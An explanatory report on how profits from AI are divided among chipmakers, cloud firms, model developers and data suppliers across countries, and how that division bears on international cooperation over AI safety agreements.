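# How AI profits are divided between countries, and what that does to cooperation on AI safety

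## Rents, value chains and safety agreements: the background

Artificial intelligence reaches its users through a chain of firms in many countries. Some build the machines that make chips, some design or manufacture the chips, some run data centres, and some supply or label data. A handful train the large models, and many thousands build products on them. A few firms in this chain, mostly American, earn far more than a normal return, while most countries supply labour, data or parts, or just buy the finished service.

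Governments have begun to discuss agreements that would limit, test or inspect the most advanced AI systems, since an accident or attack that starts in one country can harm others. Opinions differ on how the uneven division of AI profits affects the chances of such agreements. Large profits may push the leading states, chiefly the United States and China, to race for them and skimp on safety. The uneven division may also leave other states without a reason to join. Concentration might instead help, because fewer states would have to agree. Or governments may care so much more about military security that the profits hardly matter. All four views draw on ideas from economics, the study of global production and game theory.

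### Economic rent

Economic rent is income above what it takes to keep a resource or a firm in its present use. The word goes back to early nineteenth-century arguments about farmland, in which the English economist David Ricardo pointed out that the owner of a fertile field could charge more for it than the owner of a poor one without doing anything extra.

Suppose a firm sells access to an AI model for $100 million a year. It pays $30 million for computing and $20 million in wages, so its accounting profit is $50 million. Its investors have put in $300 million, which could have earned 10 per cent a year in another business of similar risk. So $30 million of the profit is the return needed to keep their money in the firm, and the remaining $20 million is rent.

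Revenue, $100 million here, is a poor guide to rent, because a firm can have enormous sales and thin margins. Accounting profit overstates rent, because it includes the normal return on capital. The buyers' gain is separate from the firm's revenue, profit and rent. If customers would have paid up to $130 million for the service, they gain $30 million, which does not appear in any accounts. Wages mostly pay for work, but they can also include rent. A researcher who earns $2 million and would do the same job for $500,000 collects $1.5 million in rent.

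If a government taxed away the whole $20 million, the firm would carry on as before, since its investors would still get their 10 per cent. Rent is therefore the part of AI income that states can fight over, or share out, without stopping production. But if five firms each spend $300 million on training models and four of them fail, the winner's profit has to be large enough to justify the risk they all took. Some of what looks like rent afterwards is the reward for that risk, which economists call quasi-rent. If a government taxes it away, nobody may invest in the next round.

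### The AI value chain

*Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) sorts the participants in AI production into six roles: infrastructure providers, data providers, model providers, intermediaries, user-facing firms and users. The infrastructure category combines chips, data centres and cloud services, but it helps to separate them when asking who earns what.

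The AI value chain starts with makers of chip equipment, such as the Dutch company ASML, which sells the machines that print circuits onto silicon. Chip manufacturers, above all TSMC in Taiwan, buy these machines and make chips under contract for designers such as Nvidia, which sell the finished processors to data-centre operators. The operators, of which Amazon, Microsoft and Google run the biggest cloud services, rent out computing time to model developers, the firms that train general-purpose models.

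Developers also need data. Some publishers and social media platforms license texts and images to them, and some workers label pictures or rate a model's answers for a wage. Developers also collect writing from the open web without paying the people who wrote it.

A model developer then sells access to its model, by subscription or for a fee per request. Intermediaries adapt the model, monitor it or connect it to a customer's records. Deployers, such as hospitals, banks, software companies or governments, use the model to produce other goods or services, which the final users pay for or get free.

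Real firms often work at more than one link of the value chain. Google designs chips, runs data centres, trains models and sells products to the public. What one part of Google supplies to another has no market price, so any division of its profit between chips and models is partly an accounting choice.

Some links in the value chain also involve no payment. Several developers publish their model weights, the learned numbers that determine how a model responds, for anyone to download. Foster's *Openness in AI and downstream governance* (2025) lists the terms attached to the main releases up to August 2025. Meta's Llama was free for firms with fewer than 700 million users, and Alibaba's Qwen1.5 for firms with fewer than 100 million. Neither licence allowed users to train other language models on the outputs, a practice known as distillation. Such terms give the supplier of a free model considerable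 control in principle, but Foster thinks the licences may be weak as contracts because owners mostly enforce them after a breach.

### Lead firms and the smile curve

Research on global value chains developed in the 1990s through studies of industries like clothing and electronics, where poorer countries did more and more of the manufacturing but still received a small part of the price. It focuses on lead firms, which decide what suppliers make, to what specification and at what price, often without owning a factory. The older explanation for poorer countries' small share, as Foster retells it, is that multinationals kept the activities that earned the most and outsourced the rest.

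Gary Gereffi, John Humphrey and Timothy Sturgeon set out the standard account of how lead firms deal with suppliers in *The governance of global value chains* (2005). They distinguished five arrangements. In a market, buyers can easily switch sellers. In a modular chain, a capable supplier makes something complicated to a written specification. In a relational chain, the knowledge involved is hard to write down, so the two firms work closely and come to depend on each other. In a captive chain, small or less capable suppliers depend on one big buyer that monitors them closely. In a hierarchy, the lead firm does the work itself. The arrangement depends on how complex the transaction is, how easily the firms can write down its requirements, and how capable the suppliers are.

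Buying access to an AI model through a standard software interface looks modular. But Foster argues that the scheme fits open models badly, because it assumes a sale and the guarantees that come with one, and a download involves neither.

The "smile curve" is a simpler picture that Stan Shih, the founder of the Taiwanese computer maker Acer, drew in the early 1990s to explain why his company should stop relying on assembly. The chart shows the stages of production in order along the bottom, from research and design through assembly to branding and sales, and plots the value added at each. The line is high at both ends and low in the middle.

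In *Who Captures Value in a Global Innovation System?* (2007), Greg Linden, Kenneth Kraemer and Jason Dedrick studied how the $299 price of a video iPod was divided among the companies that made and sold it. They estimated the cost of each part and used the suppliers' published margins to work out each supplier's profit. Apple kept about $80, and distribution and retail took about $75. The most expensive part was a Toshiba hard drive at about $73, of which roughly $20 was Toshiba's gross profit. Final assembly in China cost about $4.

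Studies of the iPhone gave similar results. Yuqing Xing and Neal Detert calculated in *How the iPhone Widens the United States Trade Deficit with the People's Republic of China* (2010) that Chinese assembly accounted for $6.50 of the roughly $179 production cost, although trade statistics counted the full $179 as a Chinese export. In 2011, Kraemer, Linden and Dedrick estimated that Apple kept 58.5 per cent of the price of an iPhone 4, while labour in China got 1.8 per cent.

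These figures do not measure rent, because a gross margin also has to cover research, marketing and head office. A lot of Apple's $80 is therefore ordinary cost. The iPod study also assigned profit to the country where a firm has its headquarters. But a state gets a firm's profit through taxes, domestic wages and residents who own shares, and many shareholders live abroad.

The smile curve does not always hold. Foster cites earlier work by Stefano Ponte and Peter Gibbon, who found that some of the steps lead firms gave up were unprofitable at the time but became profitable later, when new technology made it worthwhile to operate at large scale. In AI, the obvious exception to the curve is chip manufacturing. It sits in the middle, where profits are expected to be low, but TSMC earns very high margins on it because hardly any other company can do the work.

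### Why scarcity decides the shares

How much a link in the value chain can charge depends on how easily its customers could replace it, which may have little to do with how much it contributes. Suppose an AI service brings in $100 and needs both a special chip and an hour of data labelling. If either is missing, the service earns nothing, so in a sense each is worth the whole $100. But if another worker will do the labelling for $11, the current one cannot get more than $11. If the next best chip would make the service worse, so that it brings in only $60, the maker of the special chip can charge up to $40 more than the next best chip costs.

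Anything that makes switching harder therefore raises the seller's share. Hopkins and colleagues note that once a company has built its software around the quirks of one model, moving to another is expensive, so it tends to stay. Free models lower the seller's share, because the owner of a paid model has to keep its price down if deployers can download something nearly as good. But the free substitute may not be that close. Foster notes that OpenAI and Google released lighter versions of their main models, xAI released an old one, and few firms of any kind publish their training data.

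### What a safety agreement would ask for

A safety agreement here means an international deal that binds states to limits, tests or inspections meant to prevent serious harm from advanced AI. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviewed the proposals that researchers and campaigners had made since 2023. Most begin with a compute threshold, which applies the rules to any model whose training took more than a certain number of arithmetic operations. Training compute is only a rough guide to danger, but inspectors can measure it, and it comes from chips that few companies make.

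The proposals set very different thresholds. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil suggest 10²¹ operations, while the campaign group PauseAI suggests 10²⁵, ten thousand times more. The choice matters for politics as well as safety, because a high threshold affects a few developers in a few countries, while a low one affects many more and gives many more governments something to lose.

Above the threshold, a developer would have to test its model for dangerous capabilities, protect it from theft and let auditors examine how the company manages risk. Scholefield and colleagues want a network of national AI safety institutes to oversee this, with authority to halt a project. Some proposals add a second, higher threshold, beyond which only a joint international laboratory could train models. A state that signed up would have to let outsiders judge some of its most valuable companies, and accept the lost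 income if the judgement went against them. The tests are also immature, and Britain's institute has said that its evaluations cannot certify a system as safe.

Any such agreement has to get states to join and then to comply. A state that stays out can free-ride on the safety that others provide, and a state that joins can cheat. An agreement may do well on participation and badly on compliance, or the reverse, and it is easy to get every state to sign a text that requires nothing. Because no world government exists to punish violations, the agreement has to be self-enforcing, meaning that each member prefers to keep it without being forced, which is hard to achieve. Several proposals therefore include incentives. Robert Trager and colleagues propose that certified states restrict trade in AI products with uncertified ones. Matthijs Maas and José Jaime Villalobos suggest offering market access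 and a share of the benefits.

### The prisoner's dilemma and the assurance game

Two simple games illustrate different reasons why states might fail to restrain their AI development. In each, two states choose either to restrain development or to race. The numbers show how good each outcome is for one state, and the same numbers apply to the other with the roles reversed.

| | Both restrain | It races, rival restrains | It restrains, rival races | Both race |
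|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 3 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Assurance game | 4 | 3 | 1 | 2 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, each state does better by racing, whatever its rival does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if the rival holds back, and 2 instead of 1 if the rival races. Both therefore race and get 2, although both would have got 3 by holding back. Trust does not help, because a state that was sure its rival would hold back would still race. The states will hold back only if something changes the payoffs, such as a penalty, a payment or the prospect of losing future cooperation.

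In the assurance game, each state would rather hold back if its rival does, and races only out of fear that the rival will race. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are both stable once established. In this game, reliable inspection might be enough to secure mutual restraint.

The assurance game and the prisoner's dilemma differ only in whether a state gains more by racing alone than by restraining together. If the reward for racing alone in the assurance game rises from 3 to 5, for example because the winner collects a large rent, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma.

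### Two bargains

"International cooperation on AI" covers two negotiations, and money affects each one differently.

The leaders' bargain is between the states that host the most advanced developers, each of which agrees to hold back if the other does. The hard part is compliance. The rents matter here for their size, because they are what each side gives up by slowing down.

The wider bargain is between the leading states and everyone else: the countries that import AI, those that supply data and labour, and those like the Netherlands and Taiwan that control a scarce part of the chip supply chain. The leaders would want these countries to apply the same rules, admit inspectors and refuse to shelter developers trying to escape limits. The others would want something in return. The hard part of this bargain is getting states to join, and the rents matter here for how the parties divide them.

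Each bargain can undermine the other. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department tightened its limits on China's access to advanced chips, and the new rules also cover chips in overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power, according to the Reuters report in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). A developer could evade the limits of a treaty between Washington and Beijing in the same way, by renting computing power abroad, unless the countries with the data centres cooperated.

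### What exists in late 2026

As of early December 2026, no international agreement in force obliges the United States or China to limit advanced AI or open it to inspection. Existing international arrangements are mostly voluntary. They include the OECD's principles of 2019, UNESCO's recommendation of 2021, the G7's code of conduct of 2023 and the declarations from a series of summits.

After a summit in Washington in September, the two leading states, the United States and China, agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents and to hold talks on AI in November, as Wu (2026) reported in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which match closely except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence". Both governments mention exchanging views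 on risks and benefits, but neither mentions limits on AI.

Presidents Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. In an interview afterwards, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. Udinmwen (2026) pointed out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how that would work. According to AsiaOne, Bessent said in the same interview that American laboratories had to keep their lead over China.

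One treaty on AI exists, the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024. In October 2026 the Dutch government's treaty database, Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, listed 21 signatories, including the United States, Britain and Japan but not China. Signatories must also ratify the treaty to be bound by it, and only the European Union had done so, as the Council of Europe (2026) announced in May. The treaty needs five ratifications, three of them from Council member states, to take effect, according to the encyclopedia article *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*.

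Even then, the convention would do little about catastrophic risk, because it deals with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. A safety agreement would also have to cover areas that Article 3 leaves out. The article excludes national defence and most research on unreleased systems, and it lets states exempt activities that protect their national security (Council of Europe, 2024).

The European Union's AI Act has the furthest reach across borders of any binding rules on AI. It applies to companies that sell in the EU, wherever they are based, and puts extra duties on developers of models that took more than 10²⁵ operations to train. American and Chinese developers can avoid it by staying out of the European market, but few want to.

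## Which firms and countries earn the profits now

In 2025, AI chip makers and data centre owners earned large operating profits, while the companies that train the models lost money. By autumn 2026 one leading developer, Anthropic, was close to breaking even, but it still spent more than half of its revenue on computing. American firms collect most of the profit in the value chain, mainly from chips and data centres.

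### Chips, memory and cloud computing

These companies are usually compared by operating margin, the share of sales left after the costs of production, research, staff and wear on equipment, but before interest and tax. The chip and cloud figures below are rounded from the companies' annual accounts.

| Link | Company | Home country | Period | Revenue | Operating margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
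| Chip equipment | ASML | Netherlands | 2025 | €33bn | about 35% |
| Chip making | TSMC | Taiwan | 2025 | $122bn | 51% |
| Memory | SK Hynix | South Korea | 2025 | 97tn won (about $68bn) | 49% |
| Chip design | Nvidia | United States | Year to January 2026 | $216bn | 60% |
| Cloud | Amazon Web Services | United States | 2025 | $129bn | 35% |
| Cloud | Google Cloud | United States | 2025 | $59bn | 24% |
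| Models | Anthropic | United States | July–September 2026 | $17bn | −3% |
| Models | OpenAI | United States | 2025 | $13bn | −160% |

Nvidia's operating profit that year, about $130 billion, was larger than those of TSMC, SK Hynix and ASML combined. Its sales have kept growing. In the first quarter of its next financial year, Nvidia took in $81.6 billion, including $75.2 billion from data centres, according to *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (Wang and Chen, 2026), an analysis of whether AI shares are overpriced. That quarter's sales were more than a third of the previous year's total. Wang and Chen think some parts of the AI market look like a bubble, but not the largest infrastructure firms, because their valuations are supported by real revenue, high margins and what the paper calls bottleneck rents.

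These figures cover whole companies, and only part of the money comes from AI. TSMC also makes the processors in phones and laptops, and less than a fifth of its 2025 revenue came from AI accelerators, the specialised chips that train and run large models. ASML sells to every maker of advanced chips.

Operating margin is also a poor measure of rent for firms that own expensive buildings and equipment. Nvidia owns no chip factories, so it needs little capital, and most of its 60 per cent margin is more than investors would have required. Amazon spent around $130 billion on buildings and equipment in 2025, mostly for its cloud business, and the cloud's operating profit of about $46 billion has to provide a normal return on that investment. TSMC also builds very expensive factories, but it earned more than 30 per cent on its shareholders' equity in 2025, three times the 10 per cent used as a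 normal return in the earlier example, so it clearly collects rent. It is harder to tell whether the cloud firms do.

### What a model developer keeps

Until recently, outsiders could learn about the developers' finances only from leaks. In October 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, filed a prospectus with the American securities regulator before selling shares to the public, and a week later it added its third-quarter results.

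Anthropic's revenue was $41 million in 2023, $386 million in 2024 and $4.6 billion in 2025, according to the filing figures reported in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026). The table compares later revenue with what Anthropic paid for computing. The first-quarter computing figure is the half-year total minus the second-quarter figure.

| Period | Revenue | Computing and infrastructure | Computing as share of revenue | Operating result |
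|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $4.6bn | $7.3bn | 160% | −$8.1bn |
| January–March 2026 | $4.7bn | $3.4bn | 72% | −$1.7bn |
| April–June 2026 | $11.6bn | $5.5bn | 48% | +$1.0bn |
| July–September 2026 | $17.0bn | $9.9bn | 58% | −$0.6bn |

After paying for computing, Anthropic had about $7 billion left from its $17 billion in third-quarter sales. Salaries, marketing and other costs came to slightly more than that. Computing costs include training future models as well as answering customers' requests. A developer that stopped training would look far more profitable until its models fell behind.

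Anthropic attributed its third-quarter loss to two unusual items, according to Rijo (2026) in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*: $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for matching employees' charitable donations, and $5.0 billion of computing rented at short notice. The company says short-term computing costs it significantly more than capacity under its multi-year contracts. Over half of the quarter's computing bill was therefore at premium prices, and the premium went to suppliers with spare chips. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that Anthropic's adjusted operating margin, which excludes the donation charges and payment in shares, fell to 15 per cent from 19 per cent the quarter before. She also reports that Anthropic gave up about $600 million of revenue between the two quarters through price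 cuts and discounts, which is early evidence in the dispute over whether such margins can last.

The headline net losses are much larger but much less informative. Anthropic reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026. About $72.4 billion of it came from revaluing convertible notes and similar instruments (Franzen, 2026, *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT*). Investors can exchange these notes for shares, so the notes gain value when the company does. Accounting rules count that gain as a loss to the company, even though no money leaves it.

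Some of the rent may also have gone to employees. Anthropic recorded $2.2 billion in share-based pay for about 5,300 people in the first half of 2026, or roughly $415,000 each on top of salaries. Part of that pays for scarce skills, and the rest is probably rent.

OpenAI has not filed a prospectus, but its audited accounts for 2025 leaked. Revenue was $13.07 billion and costs were $34 billion, according to the capefearadvisors newsletter *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, which draws on reporting that the *Financial Times* verified. Close to half of those costs went to Microsoft, which supplies OpenAI's computing and owns part of the company.

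Developers have committed to pay their suppliers far more in the future. Anthropic had committed $895.4 billion by the time of the amended filing. Leases with Google and the chip company Broadcom account for nearly a third of that, and the deals with Amazon, Oracle and SpaceX are each worth more than $100 billion, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic’s quarterly revenue jumps to $17B, losses grow ahead of IPO* (2026). All five suppliers are American.

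About $69.8 billion of the total falls due in the twelve months to September 2027, the Chinese business outlet Yicai reported (吕, 2026, *Anthropic更新招股书*). If Anthropic's revenue stayed at its third-quarter level, it would bring in about $68 billion over four quarters, not quite enough to cover those payments. The partners could still cancel some of the deals, since about $213.8 billion of the total depends on conditions such as financing and permits. But about 80 per cent of the $518 billion that Anthropic had committed in an earlier draft of its prospectus was payable whether or not it used the computers (Almazora, 2026, *Anthropic's landmark IPO filing shows 12-fold revenue jump, $518B compute bill*).

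Anthropic's customers have committed to much less. Usage-based sales made up 80 per cent of its revenue in the first half of 2026, and many of its largest clients have no long-term contract. If demand for AI fell, Anthropic would take the first loss and would still owe the cloud firms.

### Following 100 dollars

Suppose an insurance company in Germany pays $100, excluding sales tax, for access to a Claude model. Only the developer's figures here come from accounts of the specific business involved. The figures for the cloud firm and the companies further down the supply chain are estimates that combine the company-wide margins above with assumptions about how costs are divided.

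**Developer.** On the third-quarter averages, the developer spends $58 on computing and $45 on everything else, including staff, marketing and the small amount it pays for data. These costs total $103, so it loses about $3 on the $100.

**Cloud firm.** We assume the whole $58 goes to one American cloud company with a 30 per cent operating margin, which is between the margins of Google's and Amazon's cloud businesses. The company keeps about $17 as operating profit and spends the other $41. We assume $20 of that pays for AI chips, $5 for the servers and cables around them, and $16 for electricity, buildings and staff.

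Nvidia, the chip designer, receives the $20. It spends about $6 on making the chips and $2 on research and overheads, which leaves $12 of operating profit.

**Memory and chip makers.** Assume that $3 of the $6 buys high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory stacked next to the processor, and $2 goes to TSMC for making and packaging the chip. The remaining $1 goes to testing and other parts. At the margins in the first table, the memory maker earns a profit of about $1.50 and TSMC about $1.

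**Equipment maker.** TSMC and the memory makers spend roughly a third of their revenue on new factories and equipment. If ASML receives somewhat less than a fifth of that spending, about 25 cents of the insurer's $100 reaches it, and 9 cents of that is profit.

| Link | Receives | Operating profit | Status of the figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer (United States) | $100 | −$3 | Company average, from the filing |
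| Cloud firm (United States) | $58 | $17 | Receipt from the filing, profit estimated |
| Chip designer (United States) | $20 | $12 | Estimated |
| Memory maker (South Korea) | $3 | $1.50 | Estimated |
| Chip maker (Taiwan) | $2 | $1 | Estimated |
| Equipment maker (Netherlands) | $0.25 | $0.09 | Estimated |

Firms with American headquarters earn about $26 of the $28.60 in operating profit at these six links, or roughly nine tenths. If the cloud margin were 10 per cent instead of 30, the American share would still be about 85 per cent. Memory prices matter more. If memory cost twice as much and Nvidia absorbed the increase, South Korea's share would rise from about 5 to about 16 per cent.

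Other arrangements divide the money differently but take little of it out of the United States. When Google rents out its own chips, it can collect both the cloud firm's profit and much of the chip designer's. If the insurer bought Claude through Amazon's or Google's cloud marketplace, the reseller would get a share of the sale. Partners such as Amazon and Google brought in about 47 per cent of Anthropic's 2025 sales, and about a third of its revenue came from outside the United States, according to 东方财富网's *Anthropic IPO文件显示 Anthropic 2025年约三分之一营收来自美国以外市场* (2026). Both figures come from a short Chinese wire item about the filing, so they are less certain than the rest.

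A third of revenue is a small share given how many users are foreign. In September 2025, Anthropic put nearly 80 per cent of Claude's consumer use outside the United States (Malay Mail, 2025). But many consumers use the free version, and according to the same report, subscriptions made up less than a fifth of 2025 revenue. Businesses that pay per request matter more to revenue, and they seem to be disproportionately American.

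The same gap between use and income is wider for Chinese developers. Akimitsu (2026), a study of concentration in the AI supply chain published in *Artificial Intelligence*, found that Chinese models with published weights drew about 66 per cent of the activity on OpenRouter in July 2026. OpenRouter is a service that passes software developers' requests to many different models. It is only one platform, and its users tend to shop around on price, so the figure overstates China's share of the whole market. If the German insurer downloaded a Chinese model and ran it on rented machines, the model's developer might earn nothing, while the cloud firm and Nvidia would be paid as before.

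### Where a firm sits, where it pays tax and who owns it

Firms with American headquarters earn nine tenths of the profit, but the share that goes to Americans may be different because it also depends on tax and on who owns the firms' shares.

The tax depends on which part of the company books the profit. Large software firms usually sell to European customers through a subsidiary, often in Ireland. Suppose the insurer pays its $100 to an Irish subsidiary, and the American parent owns the model. If the subsidiary pays the parent $90 for the right to sell access and spends $5 on its own office, it books $5 of profit in Ireland, and the rest of the profit is taxable in the United States. If the group had moved ownership of the model to Ireland, most of the profit would be taxable there. In either case, Germany, where the customer is, would collect almost no tax on the seller's profit, because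 the seller has no real operations there. While the developer makes a loss, no country collects much tax on its profits, and it can usually deduct those losses from later taxable profits.

After-tax profit belongs to the shareholders, wherever they live. Foreign investors hold more than 70 per cent of TSMC's shares, so after tax, most of the dollar it earned in the example leaves Taiwan. A country that buys all its AI from abroad can still own part of the firms that sell it. Norway's oil fund owns on average about 1.5 per cent of the world's listed companies, including Nvidia, and the state funds of Singapore and Qatar have both invested in Anthropic.

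Owners also gain before a company makes any profit, because their shares rise in value. Rijo noted that in one quarter of the first half of 2026, Amazon booked more income from its stake in Anthropic than from its whole advertising business. Amazon is also one of Anthropic's largest suppliers and resells its models, and Google is in the same position. If Anthropic's computing costs rise, Amazon loses as an owner but gains as a supplier.

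Control of Anthropic is also separate from ownership, so the investors who collect its future rents mostly cannot direct the company. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes one class of share, held by the seven founders through a company, that carries 50.1 per cent of the general shareholder vote and no right to any income. A trust holds another class, also without income, that elects a majority of the board. Anthropic's business partners mostly hold shares that earn money but carry no vote.

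The location of a developer's headquarters matters most to a government that wants to limit the firm, because the government there can pass laws the firm has to obey. To raise revenue from the firm, a government needs it to book profits in its territory.

### Links that are hard to replace

The Dutch, Taiwanese and Korean shares of the $100 are small, but there would be no advanced AI chips without the firms that earn them. Akimitsu measured how concentrated each link in the supply chain is with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which antitrust authorities use. The index is the sum of the squares of all sellers' market shares in per cent. A market with one seller scores 10,000, and a market with ten equal sellers scores 1,000. American agencies treat anything above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

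AI models scored about 1,150 for concentration by use in July 2026, and cloud services scored 1,410, so neither market counts as highly concentrated. Scores are much higher further up the supply chain. High-bandwidth memory scores 4,174, because only SK Hynix, Samsung and the American company Micron make it. Advanced packaging, which joins processor and memory into one unit, scores 8,100, with TSMC doing about 90 per cent of the work. ASML is the only company that sells extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuits, so that market scores 10,000. Nvidia supplies about 86 per cent of AI accelerators.

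Akimitsu's table lists Taiwan as making 92 per cent of the most advanced logic chips, based on research from 2021. TSMC has since opened a factory in Arizona, so the share is probably lower now, though still very high.

China's strength is in raw materials. It refines about 90 per cent of the world's rare earths and 93 per cent of its graphite, and it produces 99 per cent of primary gallium, a metal used in chips. Patterson (2026) points out in *AI's Economic Winners* that Nvidia dominates the market for a product China needs, but also depends on minerals China controls.

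Gallium producers earn hardly anything from the AI value chain because gallium is such a small part of a chip's cost. If it made up a thousandth of the cost, tripling its price would make the chip only 0.2 per cent more expensive, so even a large mark-up brings in little money. Sellers have more power when they withhold gallium, because buyers cannot replace it by spending more on other parts. China used this power in 2023, when it began to require licences for gallium exports, and in 2024, when it banned sales to the United States. The price outside China rose sharply.

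The same reasoning applies to ASML, though the sums are larger. Its machines are expensive, but each one prints chips for years, so the cost per chip is low. In 2019 the Dutch government, under American pressure, stopped ASML from shipping an extreme-ultraviolet machine to China, and Chinese chip makers have struggled to make advanced circuits since. A government can therefore have great bargaining power over AI while its companies collect little of the profit. Patterson similarly distinguishes countries that gain broadly from AI from countries that hold leverage through one key input.

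This kind of leverage is rarely absolute. ASML buys its mirrors from the German firm Zeiss and gets its light source from a subsidiary in California, so the German and US governments could both obstruct it. Market share also shows only the current situation. Akimitsu finds that mineral supply is concentrated because of where the refineries are, since gallium occurs in trace amounts in ordinary aluminium ore. Other countries could build refineries in a few years if they accepted higher costs. Nobody expects a second supplier of ASML's machines that soon.

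### Where the computing capacity is

Chips produce income only once someone installs them, and most go to the United States. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI hardware, estimates that the United States accounts for about 72 per cent of the AI computing capacity added between 2022 and June 2026, China for about 10 per cent, and all other countries for the remaining 18 per cent. The estimate depends on sales figures and public announcements, and the Chinese figure is the least certain, because Chinese companies disclose little about their data centres and get some chips through unofficial channels. A 2025 count of about 500 large AI computing clusters by Konstantin Pilz and colleagues found similar shares, with 75 per cent in the United States and 15 per cent in China, but it covered only 10 to 20 per cent of the world's capacity.

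China does far better on the number of models than on computing power. Akimitsu reports that Chinese organisations released 79 of the 164 leading models in Epoch's 2025 sample, while American ones released 68. Training a model occupies a cluster for a few months, but serving hundreds of millions of customers takes computing capacity all year. A country with a tenth of the computing power can therefore release many models but be unable to sell much use of them.

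American cloud companies own many of the data centres in Europe, Asia and the Gulf, so a country can host AI capacity without owning any of it. The host gets the construction work, some local taxes and a share of the $16 that went on electricity, buildings and staff in the example. It can also physically inspect the machines or switch them off, and that power would matter more in a safety agreement than it does to the host's income.

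## What data suppliers are paid, and why it is little

The developer spends $45 of the German insurer's $100 on everything except computing. Data suppliers get a small part of that $45, even though a model would be worthless without training data.

Three groups supply data. Owners of published works, such as authors, newspapers and photo agencies, hold the copyright in material that developers copy. Users of online services produce data by posting, clicking and chatting, and the company that runs the service gets the right to use it through terms that users don't negotiate. Data workers are paid for tasks such as labelling images, checking a model's answers or writing examples for it to imitate. A newspaper can sue a developer and a worker can turn down a task, but a user who objects can usually do little except leave.

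### What one source is worth

Suppose a developer can train a model on three news archives. With all three, the model earns $100 million a year before any payment for data. With two it earns $96 million, because the archives mostly cover the same events. With one it earns $70 million, and with none it earns nothing. Licensing costs the owners nothing, since the articles already exist, and each deal splits the gain evenly between buyer and seller.

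If an owner negotiates alone and the other two sign, refusing would cost the developer only $4 million, so that owner gets $2 million. The same is true for each owner, so the three archives together collect $6 million out of $100 million. The result changes if the owners negotiate as a group.

| Who negotiates together | Developer's loss without a deal | Payment to the group | Payment per archive |
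|---|---|---|---|
| Each archive alone | $4m | $2m | $2m |
| Two archives | $30m | $15m | $7.5m |
| All three | $100m | $50m | $16.7m |

The archives supply the same articles in every row. Only the developer's alternative changes.

The Shapley value, another way to divide the money, gives each participant the average of what it adds across every order in which the participants could join. The developer is equally likely to join first, second, third or last, adding $0, $70 million, $96 million or $100 million respectively, for an average of $66.5 million. That leaves about $11.2 million for each archive, more than five times what an owner gets alone. But the Shapley value measures contribution, and developers don't have to pay it.

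AI models are trained on text from millions of sources. Meta trained its Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion tokens, or pieces of words. A novel has about 130,000 tokens, roughly one part in 115 million of that text. If a developer used that much text, had Anthropic's 2025 revenue of $4.6 billion, and divided all that revenue among its sources in proportion to length, the novelist would get about $40.

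Users of online services get even less for their data. Reuters reported in February 2024 that Google would pay the discussion site Reddit about $60 million a year for its posts. Reddit then had about 73 million daily users, so the deal was worth about 82 cents a year for each of them, and Reddit kept the money. Daron Acemoglu and colleagues gave a further reason for such low prices in *Too Much Data* (2022). One person's data reveals something about similar people, so once enough of them have shared theirs, data from the rest is worth little.

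Bargaining as a group is difficult in practice. The group has to include nearly every close substitute. In the example, leaving out one archive cuts the group's payment from $50 million to $15 million. Competition law in many countries also treats independent sellers who agree on a price as a cartel, unless lawmakers exempt them. And a developer that has already copied the material can keep using it unless a court intervenes.

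### Data work in France, Madagascar and Venezuela

Data workers can at least withhold work they have not done yet. Tubaro, Casilli and colleagues (2025), in *Where does AI come from?*, studied how companies buy this work in France, Madagascar and Venezuela, with fieldwork between 2018 and 2022. They collected 908 questionnaires from workers on a French platform and interviewed 92 workers, clients and suppliers. In Madagascar they collected 294 questionnaires, interviewed 215 people and observed four data companies. In Spain and Latin America they collected questionnaires from 2,428 workers on two international platforms and interviewed 58 of them. Because the methods differed between places, the study is better at describing how the work is organised than at comparing pay.

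Most of the French workers did small tasks from home for an online marketplace, as one-person businesses with no employment contract. Over two thirds also had another job. In Madagascar, where home internet is expensive, local firms employed workers in offices and sold their output mainly to French clients. Venezuelans, like the French, worked alone, using international marketplaces, but they depended much more on the income because their currency had collapsed.

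Some arrangements fell between a marketplace and a firm. One French worker checked whether an American company's voice assistant had understood its users. The job came through a Chinese platform, which advertised it on a Japanese website and recruited through a Spanish subcontractor. An Italian contractor managed the daily work.

Clients bought simple preparation work, such as tagging objects in pictures, mostly on marketplaces, but preferred firms for work that had to be confidential or accurate. The most sensitive work was what the researchers call impersonation, in which people secretly do what customers believe software is doing. For example, French shops had installed "smart" cameras that were supposed to detect shoplifting automatically, but workers on the outskirts of Antananarivo were watching the footage.

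Venezuelans got the worst-paid tasks. They earned between $0.50 and $1.50 for solving a thousand captchas, the puzzles that websites use to keep out automated programs. At ten seconds each, that comes to between 18 and 54 cents an hour. A set of selfies for a face-recognition dataset paid $3 to $5. One platform limited Venezuelans to 10 per cent of the tasks in its international projects, citing poor quality. Tubaro and colleagues blame the poor quality mainly on power cuts, slow connections and old computers.

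Malagasy data workers with employment contracts had steadier incomes than marketplace workers, but their contracts were often short, their wages lagged behind inflation, and they earned about as much as other outsourcing workers in the country. Tubaro and colleagues conclude that data workers, whatever their legal status, are badly off because they are outside the companies that make the profits. Reclassifying platform workers as employees would therefore not be enough, and they suggest also making lead firms answerable for conditions along their whole supply chain, as a French law does for large multinationals.
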